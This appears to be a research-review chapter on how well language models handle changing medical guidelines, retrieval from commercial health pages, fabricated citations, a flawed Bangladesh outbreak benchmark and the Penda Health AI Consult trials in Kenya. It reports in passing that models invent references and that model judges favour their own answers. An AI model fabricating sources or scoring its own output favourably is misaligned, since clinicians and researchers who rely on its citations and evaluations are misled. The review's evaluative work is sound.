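Guidelines also change often. The current edition of WHO's malaria guidelines replaces ten earlier editions issued between February 2021 and August 2025. In April 2026, WHO (2026) announced that it had approved the quality of the first malaria medicine made for babies weighing two to five kilograms. A model whose training ended in 2025 cannot have learned about this announcement in training. The first-trimester rule may also change. *Defining safety parameters for first-trimester malaria treatment trials* notes signs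 of resistance to lumefantrine in East Africa.

National guidelines can also differ from WHO's, because countries adopt its changes at different speeds. WHO has recommended artemisinin combinations for malaria in the second and third trimesters since 2006, yet *A systematic review of the safety and efficacy of artemether-lumefantrine* (Manyando, Kayentao and colleagues, 2012) found that many African countries' policies still specified quinine throughout pregnancy. The delay was shorter for drug-resistant tuberculosis. WHO recommended a six-month regimen in 2022, and the Philippines adopted it in December 2023, according to *Clinical Outcomes and Risk Factors of Favorable and Unfavorable Treatment Outcomes* (Eva, Calapis and colleagues, 2026). Between those dates, a model that gave a Filipino doctor WHO's newest advice might have recommended drugs that the clinic could not yet order.

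### Tests on findings and guidelines that changed

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built a test from the systematic reviews of Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies and updates its conclusions as new ones appear. The full dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions, including 512 for which a later review reached a different verdict from an earlier one. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, and a 2019 update found that they may help a little. The team asked eight models, released between August 2023 and January 2025, to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence.

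The models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the changed questions. Picking one of the three labels at random would give the outdated one a third of the time. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, though by less than five points on the team's scoring scale. The result shows that the models did badly on these questions, but it is only weak evidence that they preferred old answers. The most common change was from "not enough evidence" to a definite yes or no, so many of the changes were not reversals.

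The full set of questions gives better evidence that a review's age matters. Average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, and since the models' training ran to 2023, the knowledge cutoff cannot explain most of the drop. Vladika and colleagues also searched the training text of OLMo 2, one of the few models whose training text is public, and found that the titles of older reviews generally appeared more often. Newer reviews may also ask narrower questions, which could explain some of the decline.

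TempoMed-Bench is a more convincing test because it separates outdated answers from other errors. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between editions of a guideline. Each question offers the current recommendation, the superseded one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the superseded one 15% and the other two wrong answers together only 3%. Its errors were therefore usually outdated recommendations, whereas random errors would have fallen on the other two wrong answers twice as often as on the superseded one. GPT-4o, an older model, chose the superseded answer only 8% of the time, largely because it chose "I don't know" for more than a third of the questions.

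Models' accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the knowledge cutoff. Guan and colleagues think accuracy fell because recent guidelines have had less time to gather citations. A user therefore cannot assume a model is reliable on everything published before its cutoff.

The team also asked the models what the older edition had recommended, giving its year. Accuracy fell to between a quarter and just over half of the level for current recommendations, so models seem not to link recommendations firmly to their dates. This could matter a good deal in countries that adopt changes late. A nurse whose ministry still uses its 2019 guideline needs the 2019 rule, and the models did worst on that kind of question. But the test used published guidelines from bodies such as professional societies, so applying its results to a health ministry's documents is an inference.

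Much medical advice stays the same from one edition of a guideline to the next, which limits the harm from out-of-date sources. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) examined 20 cases in which a model had followed a guideline newer than the model, and found that the new guideline had sometimes kept an old recommendation. It also found that GPT-5 named the right guideline only 28% of the time. A health worker will often not learn from the model which edition an answer comes from.

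### When the model has the new document

Giving the model the current guideline helps a lot. WHO published new hepatitis B guidelines on 29 March 2024. Five or six days later, Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, asked GPT-4 about five invented patients whose treatment the new edition had changed. One was a 36-year-old man with abnormal liver tests and 3,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood. The new edition had lowered the threshold for treating him from 20,000 units to 2,000, so a model using the 2015 edition would not recommend treatment. Seven doctors in Germany judged 51% of the answers consistent with the new guidelines when GPT-4 relied on its training, and 91% when the team attached the document. The test was small, with five patients and one old model, but an effect that large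 is probably real.

Giving a model the right document is easier than finding that document. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of search tools. In this part of the test, it scored 79.7% without them, 85.3% with one set and 76.6% with the other. In one failure they traced, the model had found the correct guideline, but a general web search had added conflicting pages. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, a test on neurology, found that models with retrieval sometimes merged older guidance with the current version. A ministry that builds its own document store would have to remove old editions as well as add new ones.

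A model given the new text may still apply only part of the change. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline changes, giving them the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but it included everything that had changed in only 77.9%. For the malaria rule, an answer could name artemether-lumefantrine but omit the warning that combinations containing sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine remain unsuitable in early pregnancy.

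Qwen3-4B, which can run on an ordinary laptop, gave correct advice in 80.2% of cases and stated the complete change in guidance in 58.5%. Two clinicians checked 300 of its answers and judged 144 incomplete. Of these, 61 were also clinically wrong and the other 83 were acceptable, so the completeness score exaggerates the danger. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence first, the share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, while the share with the complete change stayed almost the same. Omissions seem to be a bigger problem than outdated content, at least once the model has the new guidance.

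A country's guideline may not be online. *Adequacy of recommendations for adverse event management* searched websites and guideline collections for the tuberculosis guidelines of the 30 countries with the most cases, and could not obtain those of five. A chatbot that searches for a few seconds probably wouldn't find them either. It would then have to answer from WHO's guideline or another country's, and the answer might read just as well as one based on the right guideline.

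Models may fail to cite a guideline that is available online if few other pages refer to it. *GP or ChatGPT?* tested six models on 24 descriptions of patients with infections, each of which named the patient's country. The models cited the correct national antibiotic guideline in 0% to 13% of the Norwegian cases, much less often than they did overall. The human doctors always cited the correct one. Norway is rich and its guidelines are easy to find, so its small population and little-spoken language are more likely causes. Many poorer countries share one or both of these disadvantages, but the test did not include any of them.

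### Data voids and pages that sell something

A data void is a question that few reliable pages answer, so poor ones fill the search results. Voids form around new rumours, unproven treatments and local remedies, and probably form more easily in languages with little text online. People selling a cure that does not work have a strong incentive to publish several pages about it, while health ministries rarely publish any.

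Retrieval can bring those pages into an answer. The software turns the user's question into a search, a search engine ranks the matching pages, and the model writes its answer from some of them. Someone who opened a clinic's website would see the prices and the booking form, but a chatbot's answer presents the clinic's claims in the same style as everything else, with a small link at the end.

A study from Simon Fraser University in Canada, published in November 2026, examined the sources chatbots link to when asked about stem-cell treatments. Researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells can help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy, running the questions from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto. The university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that 540 queries produced 5,025 links. About half led to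 research institutions, 23.4% to businesses selling treatments, and only 3.7% to governments and other public institutions. Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, said that many of the stem-cell businesses made unsupported claims about treating these conditions.

For-profit providers made up 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Google's Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 8% from DeepSeek, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok. All six could draw on the same web, so most of the difference must come from how each product searches and selects pages. Developers can therefore reduce the problem without waiting for the web to improve. However, a count of links does not measure how often the answers endorsed the treatments, because a chatbot could link to a clinic while warning against it, or link to a university's page while giving bad advice.

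About one in six of the for-profit links led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy unrelated to stem cells that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches. If so, businesses are already publishing pages for this purpose that chatbots pick up, even if the clinics were targeting only search engines. Someone could use the same method to spread a false claim about a vaccine. But the researchers did not plant any pages, so their study cannot show how many it would take to change an answer, or how often a chatbot would reject the false claim.

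A wider audit in the journal *BMJ Open* judged 250 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. Epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026) lists stem-cell therapies, nutrition and performance supplements among the riskiest topics. Half of the answers were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The audit counted incomplete answers as well as inaccurate ones, so the problematic answers were not necessarily all false.

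### Questions that assume something false

Sometimes the user's question contains the false claim, and models tend to accept it unless their developers have trained them to object. *Chatbots in Radiology* describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT and Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, about categories that do not exist in a standard system for scoring lung scans, and both answered confidently. These were early models, and newer ones may well do better.

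Health workers could easily ask questions that rely on out-of-date guidance without realizing it. *Severe malaria intervention status in Nigeria*, a workshop report, calls on health workers to stop injecting the drug arteether for malaria because national guidelines recommend other treatments. A nurse who has always used it might ask a model for the right dose for a child. A good answer would begin by saying that the child needs a different drug. An answer that gave only the dose could be accurate but still lead to the wrong treatment.

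Retrieval can make this worse, since a search for "best stem-cell clinic for autism" mostly finds pages that share the assumption that stem cells treat autism. In *The generative illusion*, Joseph, Jose and Jose (2025) worry that a chatbot asked whether vaccines cause autism might summarize both sides neutrally, making the claim seem more credible than it is. They argue that this could happen but did not measure how often it does.

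### References to papers that do not exist

Medical journals are usually a good place to check a doubtful claim, but some of the papers they publish now contain made-up references. An audit led by Columbia University found more than 4,000 fabricated citations in biomedical papers and attributed them to AI, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fabricated Citations Undermine Biomedical Research Integrity*. The journals had not corrected them. The OECD labels this summary as AI-generated, so some details may be wrong.

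A false reference can begin when a researcher asks a model for a source to support a sentence. The model produces plausible authors, a real journal and a title that states exactly the finding the researcher needs. If neither the researcher nor the journal checks the reference, it gets published, and other authors may copy it. A later model could then be trained on several genuine papers that cite the study, with nothing in them to show that it never took place. The count of fabricated citations does not show that later models repeat them, but there is no obvious reason why they wouldn't.

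Models still produce references with incorrect or fabricated details, as most of the references in the neurology test showed. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of chatbots that inform patients and also found that citations were often unreliable. Anyone with an internet connection can search for a title in PubMed, a free index of medical papers. This takes a minute and catches most invented papers, but it doesn't catch a real paper whose findings the model has misreported. It is also worth searching for the title of any ministry strategy document that a model cites.

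### What researchers have measured in poorer countries

Most of these tests used guidelines, users or search results from rich countries. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, found 96 studies of models in health communication, of which 46 came from the United States, two from India and none from sub-Saharan Africa. No comparable study has counted the commercial links that chatbots give to users in Lagos or Dhaka. Joseph, Jose and Jose, who work in India, argue that misinformation from models is a greater danger in LMICs, where health systems are overburdened and fewer people are used to judging online sources. That is plausible, but clinics may put less effort into search rankings where few people can afford their treatments.

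*Applications of large language models in cardiovascular disease* describes a study in which researchers typed "heart attack what to do" into Bing Chat, Microsoft's early search chatbot, in three countries. The answers met 16.8% of the recommendations for first aid in the United States, 8.6% in Gambia and 7.3% in India. Some gave the wrong emergency number, and they often left out calling an ambulance. As expected, the answers were worse in the two poorer countries, but the study used one question and a product that is now several years old, and the American answers also missed most of the recommendations.

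Health workers' knowledge goes out of date too. The Nigerian workshop reported that frontline staff knew little about the updated malaria guidelines. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study based on written cases from Kenyan primary care, clinicians' answers averaged 2.86 for agreement with medical guidelines, while the models' answers averaged between 4.25 and 4.72 on the same scale. Written answers probably understate what clinicians know, because busy people leave out steps that seem obvious, which models seldom do. Still, the gap is large enough that a model with some outdated guidance could easily be more up to date than the person asking it.

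## Testing models on outbreaks in Bangladesh

Doctors can grade a model's answer about pneumonia from their own knowledge, but they need records to grade its answer about how many people an outbreak killed. Bangladesh's records have large gaps. Civil registration there covered only 17% of deaths, according to *Excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic (2020–2021) in an urban community*, and hospitals, the main source of information on causes of death, were not linked to the registration system.

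A study from March 2026 tried to measure how well four models know the history of Bangladesh's outbreaks. An automatic check found that about a third of the answers contradicted the reference text, and that the text supported only one answer in 17. These poor results probably come largely from the measuring tools, which researchers also use in many other tests of models.

### How the study scored 400 answers

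The four models were GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 3 and Mistral-7B, a small model that can run on a laptop. The researcher gathered reference passages on COVID-19, dengue, chikungunya (a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and joint pain) and Nipah (a rare, often fatal virus carried by bats), and the models themselves wrote 100 questions from them. Each model then answered all 100 questions in English, giving 400 answers.

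To illustrate the scoring, suppose a passage reads "People in Bangladesh usually catch Nipah by drinking raw date-palm sap that bats have contaminated", and the question asks how people catch the virus. One model correctly replies "from raw date-palm sap". Another gives a three-sentence answer, also correct, which adds that Nipah can spread from person to person.

The first measurement is similarity, which compares the models' answers with each other. Software called an embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, 384 of them in this case. It then compares two lists, *a* and *b*, by the angle between them:

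similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the answers have little in common. Four answers make six pairs to compare. The two Nipah answers would probably get a middling score because one includes more information.

The second measurement, entailment, compares an answer with the passage. The software estimates the probability of each of three labels. "Entailment" means that if the passage is true, the answer must also be true. "Contradiction" means they cannot both be true, and "neutral" covers everything else. The short Nipah answer should get "entailment". The longer one should get "neutral", because the passage does not mention spread between people.

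For the third measurement, a model rated each answer from 1 to 5. The judges were GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, which were also two of the models being tested.

The entailment software labelled 32.8% of the answers as contradictions (about 131 of the 400) and 5.8% as entailed (about 23), leaving roughly 61% as neutral. The four models did not reach the study's threshold for high agreement on any of the 100 questions. Their answers diverged strongly on 18 questions, all about COVID-19.

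### Four dengue totals for one year

These labels are only as accurate as the passages. Suppose a question asks how many people died of dengue in Bangladesh in 2023, the year of its worst recorded outbreak. One article that the study cites, *Dengue fever in Bangladesh* (Ogieuhi, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), gives 327 deaths for 2023 in its table of annual figures but 989 by the end of September in its abstract. Sharif, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *The Epidemiologic and Clinical Characteristics of the 2023 Dengue Outbreak in Bangladesh*, counted 1,393 deaths in an outbreak they described as still under way. Hasan, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023 fatal dengue outbreak in Bangladesh highlights a paradigm shift*, added up the health ministry's daily reports for the whole year and reached 1,705.

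| Source of the 2023 figure | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ogieuhi and colleagues, annual table | 69,483 | 327 |
| Ogieuhi and colleagues, January to September | 203,406 | 989 |
| Sharif and colleagues | 277,801 | 1,393 |
| Hasan and colleagues, full year | 321,179 | 1,705 |

The lowest figure, 327, is almost certainly a partial count copied into a table of full years. Ogieuhi and colleagues report 47 deaths by the end of June and 204 more in July, so the total must have passed 327 in August. If the reference passage came from that table, a model's correct answer of 1,705 would contradict it. The study does not identify its passages, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

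Even the full-year total includes only patients who reached certain hospitals. Hasan and colleagues explain that the ministry collected data from 77 hospitals in Dhaka and from district hospitals elsewhere.

The difficulty is greater for COVID-19. Bangladesh's official death toll is around 29,000, but *Excess mortality during COVID-19 pandemic in Bangladesh* (Hossain, Akter and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a substantial undercount. A model that gave a higher and perhaps more accurate estimate would contradict a passage that used the official figure. A fair question would have to specify reported or estimated deaths.

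### When models agree

The study acknowledges that agreement between models does not make an answer correct, and other research suggests that agreement is weaker evidence than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

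*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in a subject closer to a planner's work. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. A planner who asks three chatbots a question and accepts the common answer is therefore checking much less than it seems.

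Disagreement between models should be more useful, because if two models give different dengue death tolls for the same year and the same definition, at least one is wrong. But the study's similarity software, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, can barely detect such differences. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1,000 questions about finance, each with two answers that differed only in a number. One question was who owned over 15% of a company, and the answers gave stakes of 20% and 5%. The software placed the right answer closer to the question 50.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Writing the numbers in 17 other formats made almost no difference.

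Newer software has a related weakness. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that similarity scores from 19 of 24 models followed how numbers were written more closely than how large they were. Such a model could score 1,705 as more similar to 17,050 than to 1,698.

The software may therefore rate two answers as similar even when their death tolls are very different, or rate two correct answers as different because one is longer or starts with the history of the disease. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 also processes only the first 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words, so the comparison may have left out the death toll if GPT-4 gave it in the fourth paragraph.

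Comparing answers with the passage instead of with each other would not have fixed this. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) tested simple ways of detecting hallucinations and found that false answers to short questions tended to be more similar to the source than true ones. ChatGPT had written the false answers to sound plausible, which may exaggerate the effect, but plausible errors also matter most in practice.

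### Why GPT-4 scored 0% on entailment

According to the entailment check, the passages supported none of GPT-4's 100 answers. GPT-4 is unlikely to have gotten every question wrong, since specialists in the Nepali study judged half of its answers to sexual health questions accurate, even though many of those questions were in Nepali.

More likely, GPT-4's answers were too long for the software to handle. An answer counts as entailed only if the passage supports all of it, so adding one correct detail that the passage doesn't mention can change "entailment" to "neutral", as with the longer Nipah answer. *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (2023) points out that developers usually built entailment models for pairs of single sentences, and that these models perform poorly when the passage and the answer each contain several sentences.

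An answer's style can also affect its entailment score. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, used the same entailment software as the Bangladesh study, bart-large-mnli. They found that a cautious opening such as "Based on the provided context" lowered the score even when the answer was correct. GPT-4 may also have given general answers where the passages contained local details. Such answers would be less useful to a Bangladeshi planner, but not false.

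A more serious problem is that the 32.8% contradiction rate may include answers that were merely unrelated to the passage. Giri and colleagues found that bart-large-mnli gave a contradiction probability of about 0.99 both to real contradictions and to unrelated text, so they decided not to use its contradiction score as evidence against an answer. In the Bangladesh study, an answer about hospital crowding might have counted as a contradiction when the passage covered mosquito control. Some of the 131 answers surely were wrong, but we cannot tell how many from the rate.

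Entailment checks can still help when researchers set them up well. Faujdar and Kadvani found that a different entailment model rated a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspect than a randomly chosen faithful text 80% of the time for short answers and 57% of the time for summaries of long documents. Chance would be 50%. When they split the documents into chunks and the summaries into sentences, and checked every sentence against every chunk, the figure for summaries rose to 68%. This took about 20 times as much computation but still ran on a laptop. The Bangladesh answers would be worth rescoring this way.

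### Judge scores without a judge

Having one model mark another's answers is cheap. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) cites research in which model judges agreed well with expert physicians, but warns that researchers must check a judge against physicians before relying on it.

One reason is that models favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written them. To separate favouritism from quality, the team compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by an average of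 1.22 places out of eight. Telling the models who had written each answer reduced the bias only slightly.

A model acting as judge also tends to score weaker models too highly. Kim and colleagues found that this happens because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The Bangladesh study used GPT-4 and Gemini Pro as judges while also testing them, so both problems could have affected its results.

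The judge scores have a more basic flaw. The paper lists among its limitations that they were "synthetically generated in one experimental run" because evaluation files were missing, so made-up numbers stand in for ratings of the answers. The paper adds that the overall trends matched expected behaviour, but this is not reassuring, since whoever generates scores can make them match expectations.

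The paper nevertheless treats the near-zero correlation between the judges' hallucination scores and the contradiction labels as confirmation that the two methods capture different aspects of accuracy. Synthetic scores would have shown no correlation even if both methods measured the same thing, because the scores were not derived from the answers.

### Recalculating the Hybrid Factual Score

The study combines its measurements into one number for each model, the Hybrid Factual Score. It is a weighted sum of three components:

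score = 0.5 × first component + 0.3 × second + 0.2 × third

Mistral-7B scored 0.507 and GPT-4 scored 0.409. The paper concludes that smaller open models can match or beat larger commercial ones on factual stability. A ministry that believed this might put Mistral-7B on clinic laptops and expect it to give better answers than a much stronger online model.

The gap between the two models is 0.507 − 0.409 = 0.098. The score is a weighted sum, so each component contributes the difference between the two models on that component, multiplied by its weight. The judges' 1-to-5 scale first has to be converted to a 0-to-1 scale, usually by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, which turns a 3 into 0.5.

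With that conversion, the synthetic judge scores account for about half of the gap, or roughly 0.05. One point on the judges' scale is enough to produce a difference of this size, even at the smallest weight (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). If the study divided the scores by 5 instead, they would account for closer to 40% of the gap.

The rest of Mistral-7B's lead depends on the automatic checks, including the one that gave GPT-4 no credit for any answer. There is no good reason to think that Mistral-7B knew more about Bangladesh's outbreaks. There is also no good reason to accept the paper's suggestion that Llama 3 may suit public information systems because its scores varied least. A model can be consistently wrong, and the synthetic scores may account for part of Llama 3's consistency.

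The paper defends the Hybrid Factual Score by noting that it correlates strongly with the entailment results. But those results are part of the score, so the two would correlate even if neither reflected factual accuracy.

### What the study still supports

The concentration of disagreement on COVID-19 is probably real. Even if half of the 100 questions had been about COVID-19, the chance of all 18 high-divergence questions falling in that half at random would be less than one in 260,000. The software's faults affected all four diseases, so they cannot easily explain this concentration.

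The cause of the weaker agreement on COVID-19 is less clear. The paper attributes it to changing guidance and conflicting early reports, which is plausible because old advice stays in training text for a long time. But the COVID-19 questions may also have been broader, and a broad question can have several good answers with little in common. The models may have agreed more closely on Nipah because they all repeated the same few general facts, rather than because they knew more about it.

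The study's other main argument is that errors do more damage where users cannot check them. This is sensible and does not depend on the scores, but the study did not test it. No health worker or official took part, so the study has no data on whether anyone would have believed a wrong answer, checked it or acted on it.

### A better test

A better test would collect questions from people who need the answers, such as district health officers, and put those questions to the models in Bangla as well as English. Every reference answer would have a date and a definition. For dengue deaths in 2023, the reference might be "1,705 deaths reported by the ministry's hospitals, January to December". A reply of 989 would count as out of date, and a reply of 170 as wrong. A short program can calculate how far off a numerical answer is, so these answers don't need similarity software.

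In Britain, *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) built more than 8,000 questions from 687 official public health documents. Bangladesh would probably have fewer suitable documents, so local experts would have to do more of the work of building the test. They could decide which of several published totals to use, and mark some questions as having no reliable answer. The test should reward a model for responding to those questions that no reliable answer exists.

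Experts should also mark the answers, without knowing which model wrote each one. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* shows that this is feasible. In that Kenyan project, panels of physicians rated answers to 507 locally written cases on 11 criteria, including safety and fit with local conditions. If experts cannot mark every answer, a model from a company whose models are not being tested could mark the rest, provided that its marks agree with the experts' on a sample that both have marked.

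The number of questions also matters. If a model gets half of 100 questions right, its score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish most models. With 400 questions, the margin falls to about 5 points.

Finally, a new test should use current models and run each one with and without web search. A model that never learned the 2023 dengue total might still find it by searching, but it might also find the table that gives 327.

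## Health workers using models in Kenya, Rwanda and Nigeria

Tests that grade only a model's written answers don't measure how health workers use them. A health worker may ignore good advice or act on bad advice. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, where about 100 clinical officers treat more than 1,000 patients a day. Three studies of AI Consult, Penda's software for checking consultations, found better notes or safer plans in some visits, but none showed that patients recovered better. Research in Rwanda and Nigeria helps explain how notes or plans can improve without evidence of better recovery.

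### How AI Consult checks a consultation

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow box on her screen displayed a note that his heart rate was high and advice to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

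AI Consult runs in the background while the officer types notes into the clinic's electronic record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes five parts of the record that trigger a check: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. When the officer moves on from one of these parts, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It adds a prompt, a set of standing instructions that describes Penda's clinics, summarises the relevant Kenyan guidelines and gives examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

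A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red warning, for example about notes with no vital signs or a prescription for an antibiotic the patient does not need, opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can still leave the plan unchanged.

Much of the design work went into deciding when to interrupt officers. Penda first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Early versions also gave red alerts for so many missing details in the patient's history that the team feared officers would stop reading the alerts, so it loosened the rule.

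### Fewer errors in the notes

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to 57 clinicians and withheld it from 49, choosing at random within each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. The error rates come from a random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

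From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (plausible range 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, a drop of about 7 percentage points. Combined with the 13% relative reduction, this implies a treatment error rate of about 57% without the tool and 49% with it. The same calculation for diagnosis gives about 35% and 29%.

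Error rates that high suggest a strict standard for what counts as an error. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the unusually high starting rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions.

The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult encourages fuller notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Since the raters could mark a plan down for omitting advice to the patient, part of the improvement may come from officers writing down advice they would have given anyway. The raters also often disagreed with one another, but this is less of a concern because random disagreement tends to make a real difference harder to detect, not to create a false one.

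The software had little effect without a campaign to promote it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily be chance. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers and showed each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Among clinicians without access, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display, it stayed near 40%. A ministry that bought the software without the coaching would probably see a smaller effect.

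Consultations also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 minutes for those without it, which is a substantial drawback when other patients are waiting.

About eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, and Penda had no answer from about 60% of patients. Patients' behavior after a visit is also an imperfect measure of the quality of their care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the drug they wanted.

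Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the rollout, two of them about deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have access to AI Consult. The tool had recorded several red alerts calling for a closer check of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician did have access. The tool recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alert. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but in three cases it failed to suggest a safer course, including one involving a medicine that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy.

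OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the raters. The blinding limits how much this could have affected the ratings, but an independent trial was needed.

### Harmful advice in 1,469 records

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when the clinician pressed a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined its use between July and September 2024. Thirty Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 records, comparing the notes before the advice, the advice and the final notes.

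The doctors found hallucinations in 50 records (3.4%). In one, GPT-4o expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision". The doctors also judged that 99% of the answers agreed fully or mostly with local guidelines. Yet they considered advice in 115 answers (7.8%) potentially harmful, most often because it recommended an inappropriate medicine or left out a serious alternative diagnosis. Both results are possible because an answer can follow the guidelines on most points and still recommend the wrong drug.

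Of the 115 harmful pieces of advice, 67 reached the final notes in whole or in part. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

According to the paper's abstract, the tool fully removed a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 encounters, or 12.1% of the cases in which clinicians amended their notes. These figures don't match, because clinicians amended 552 records and 118 is 21.4% of 552. According to the full text, the tool removed the risk fully in 67 cases (12.1%) and partly in another 51.

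| Effect on the final notes | Fully | Partly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice reduced a risk in the clinician's notes | 67 | 51 | 118 |
| Clinician adopted harmful advice | 25 | 42 | 67 |

By this count, the tool did more good than harm. The count ignores severity, however, and one dangerous dose could outweigh several small improvements.

Agweyu and colleagues were concerned that clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice. Inaction could explain much of this gap, since clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of all encounters. When the team reviewed the most serious cases again, most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changes nothing after such an endorsement appears to have adopted harmful advice, while one who changes nothing after a useful correction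 appears to have rejected helpful advice.

In 362 encounters, clinicians kept a risky plan even though the model had offered useful guidance. Some had lost confidence in the model because it recommended drugs or tests their clinics did not have.

### The randomised trial

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues used the newer traffic-light version and measured what happened to patients. It ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had AI Consult. Researchers telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, then decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death.

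Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the trial's main result, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, suggests lower odds of failure with it.

The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of patients without one. An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds with the tool. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08:

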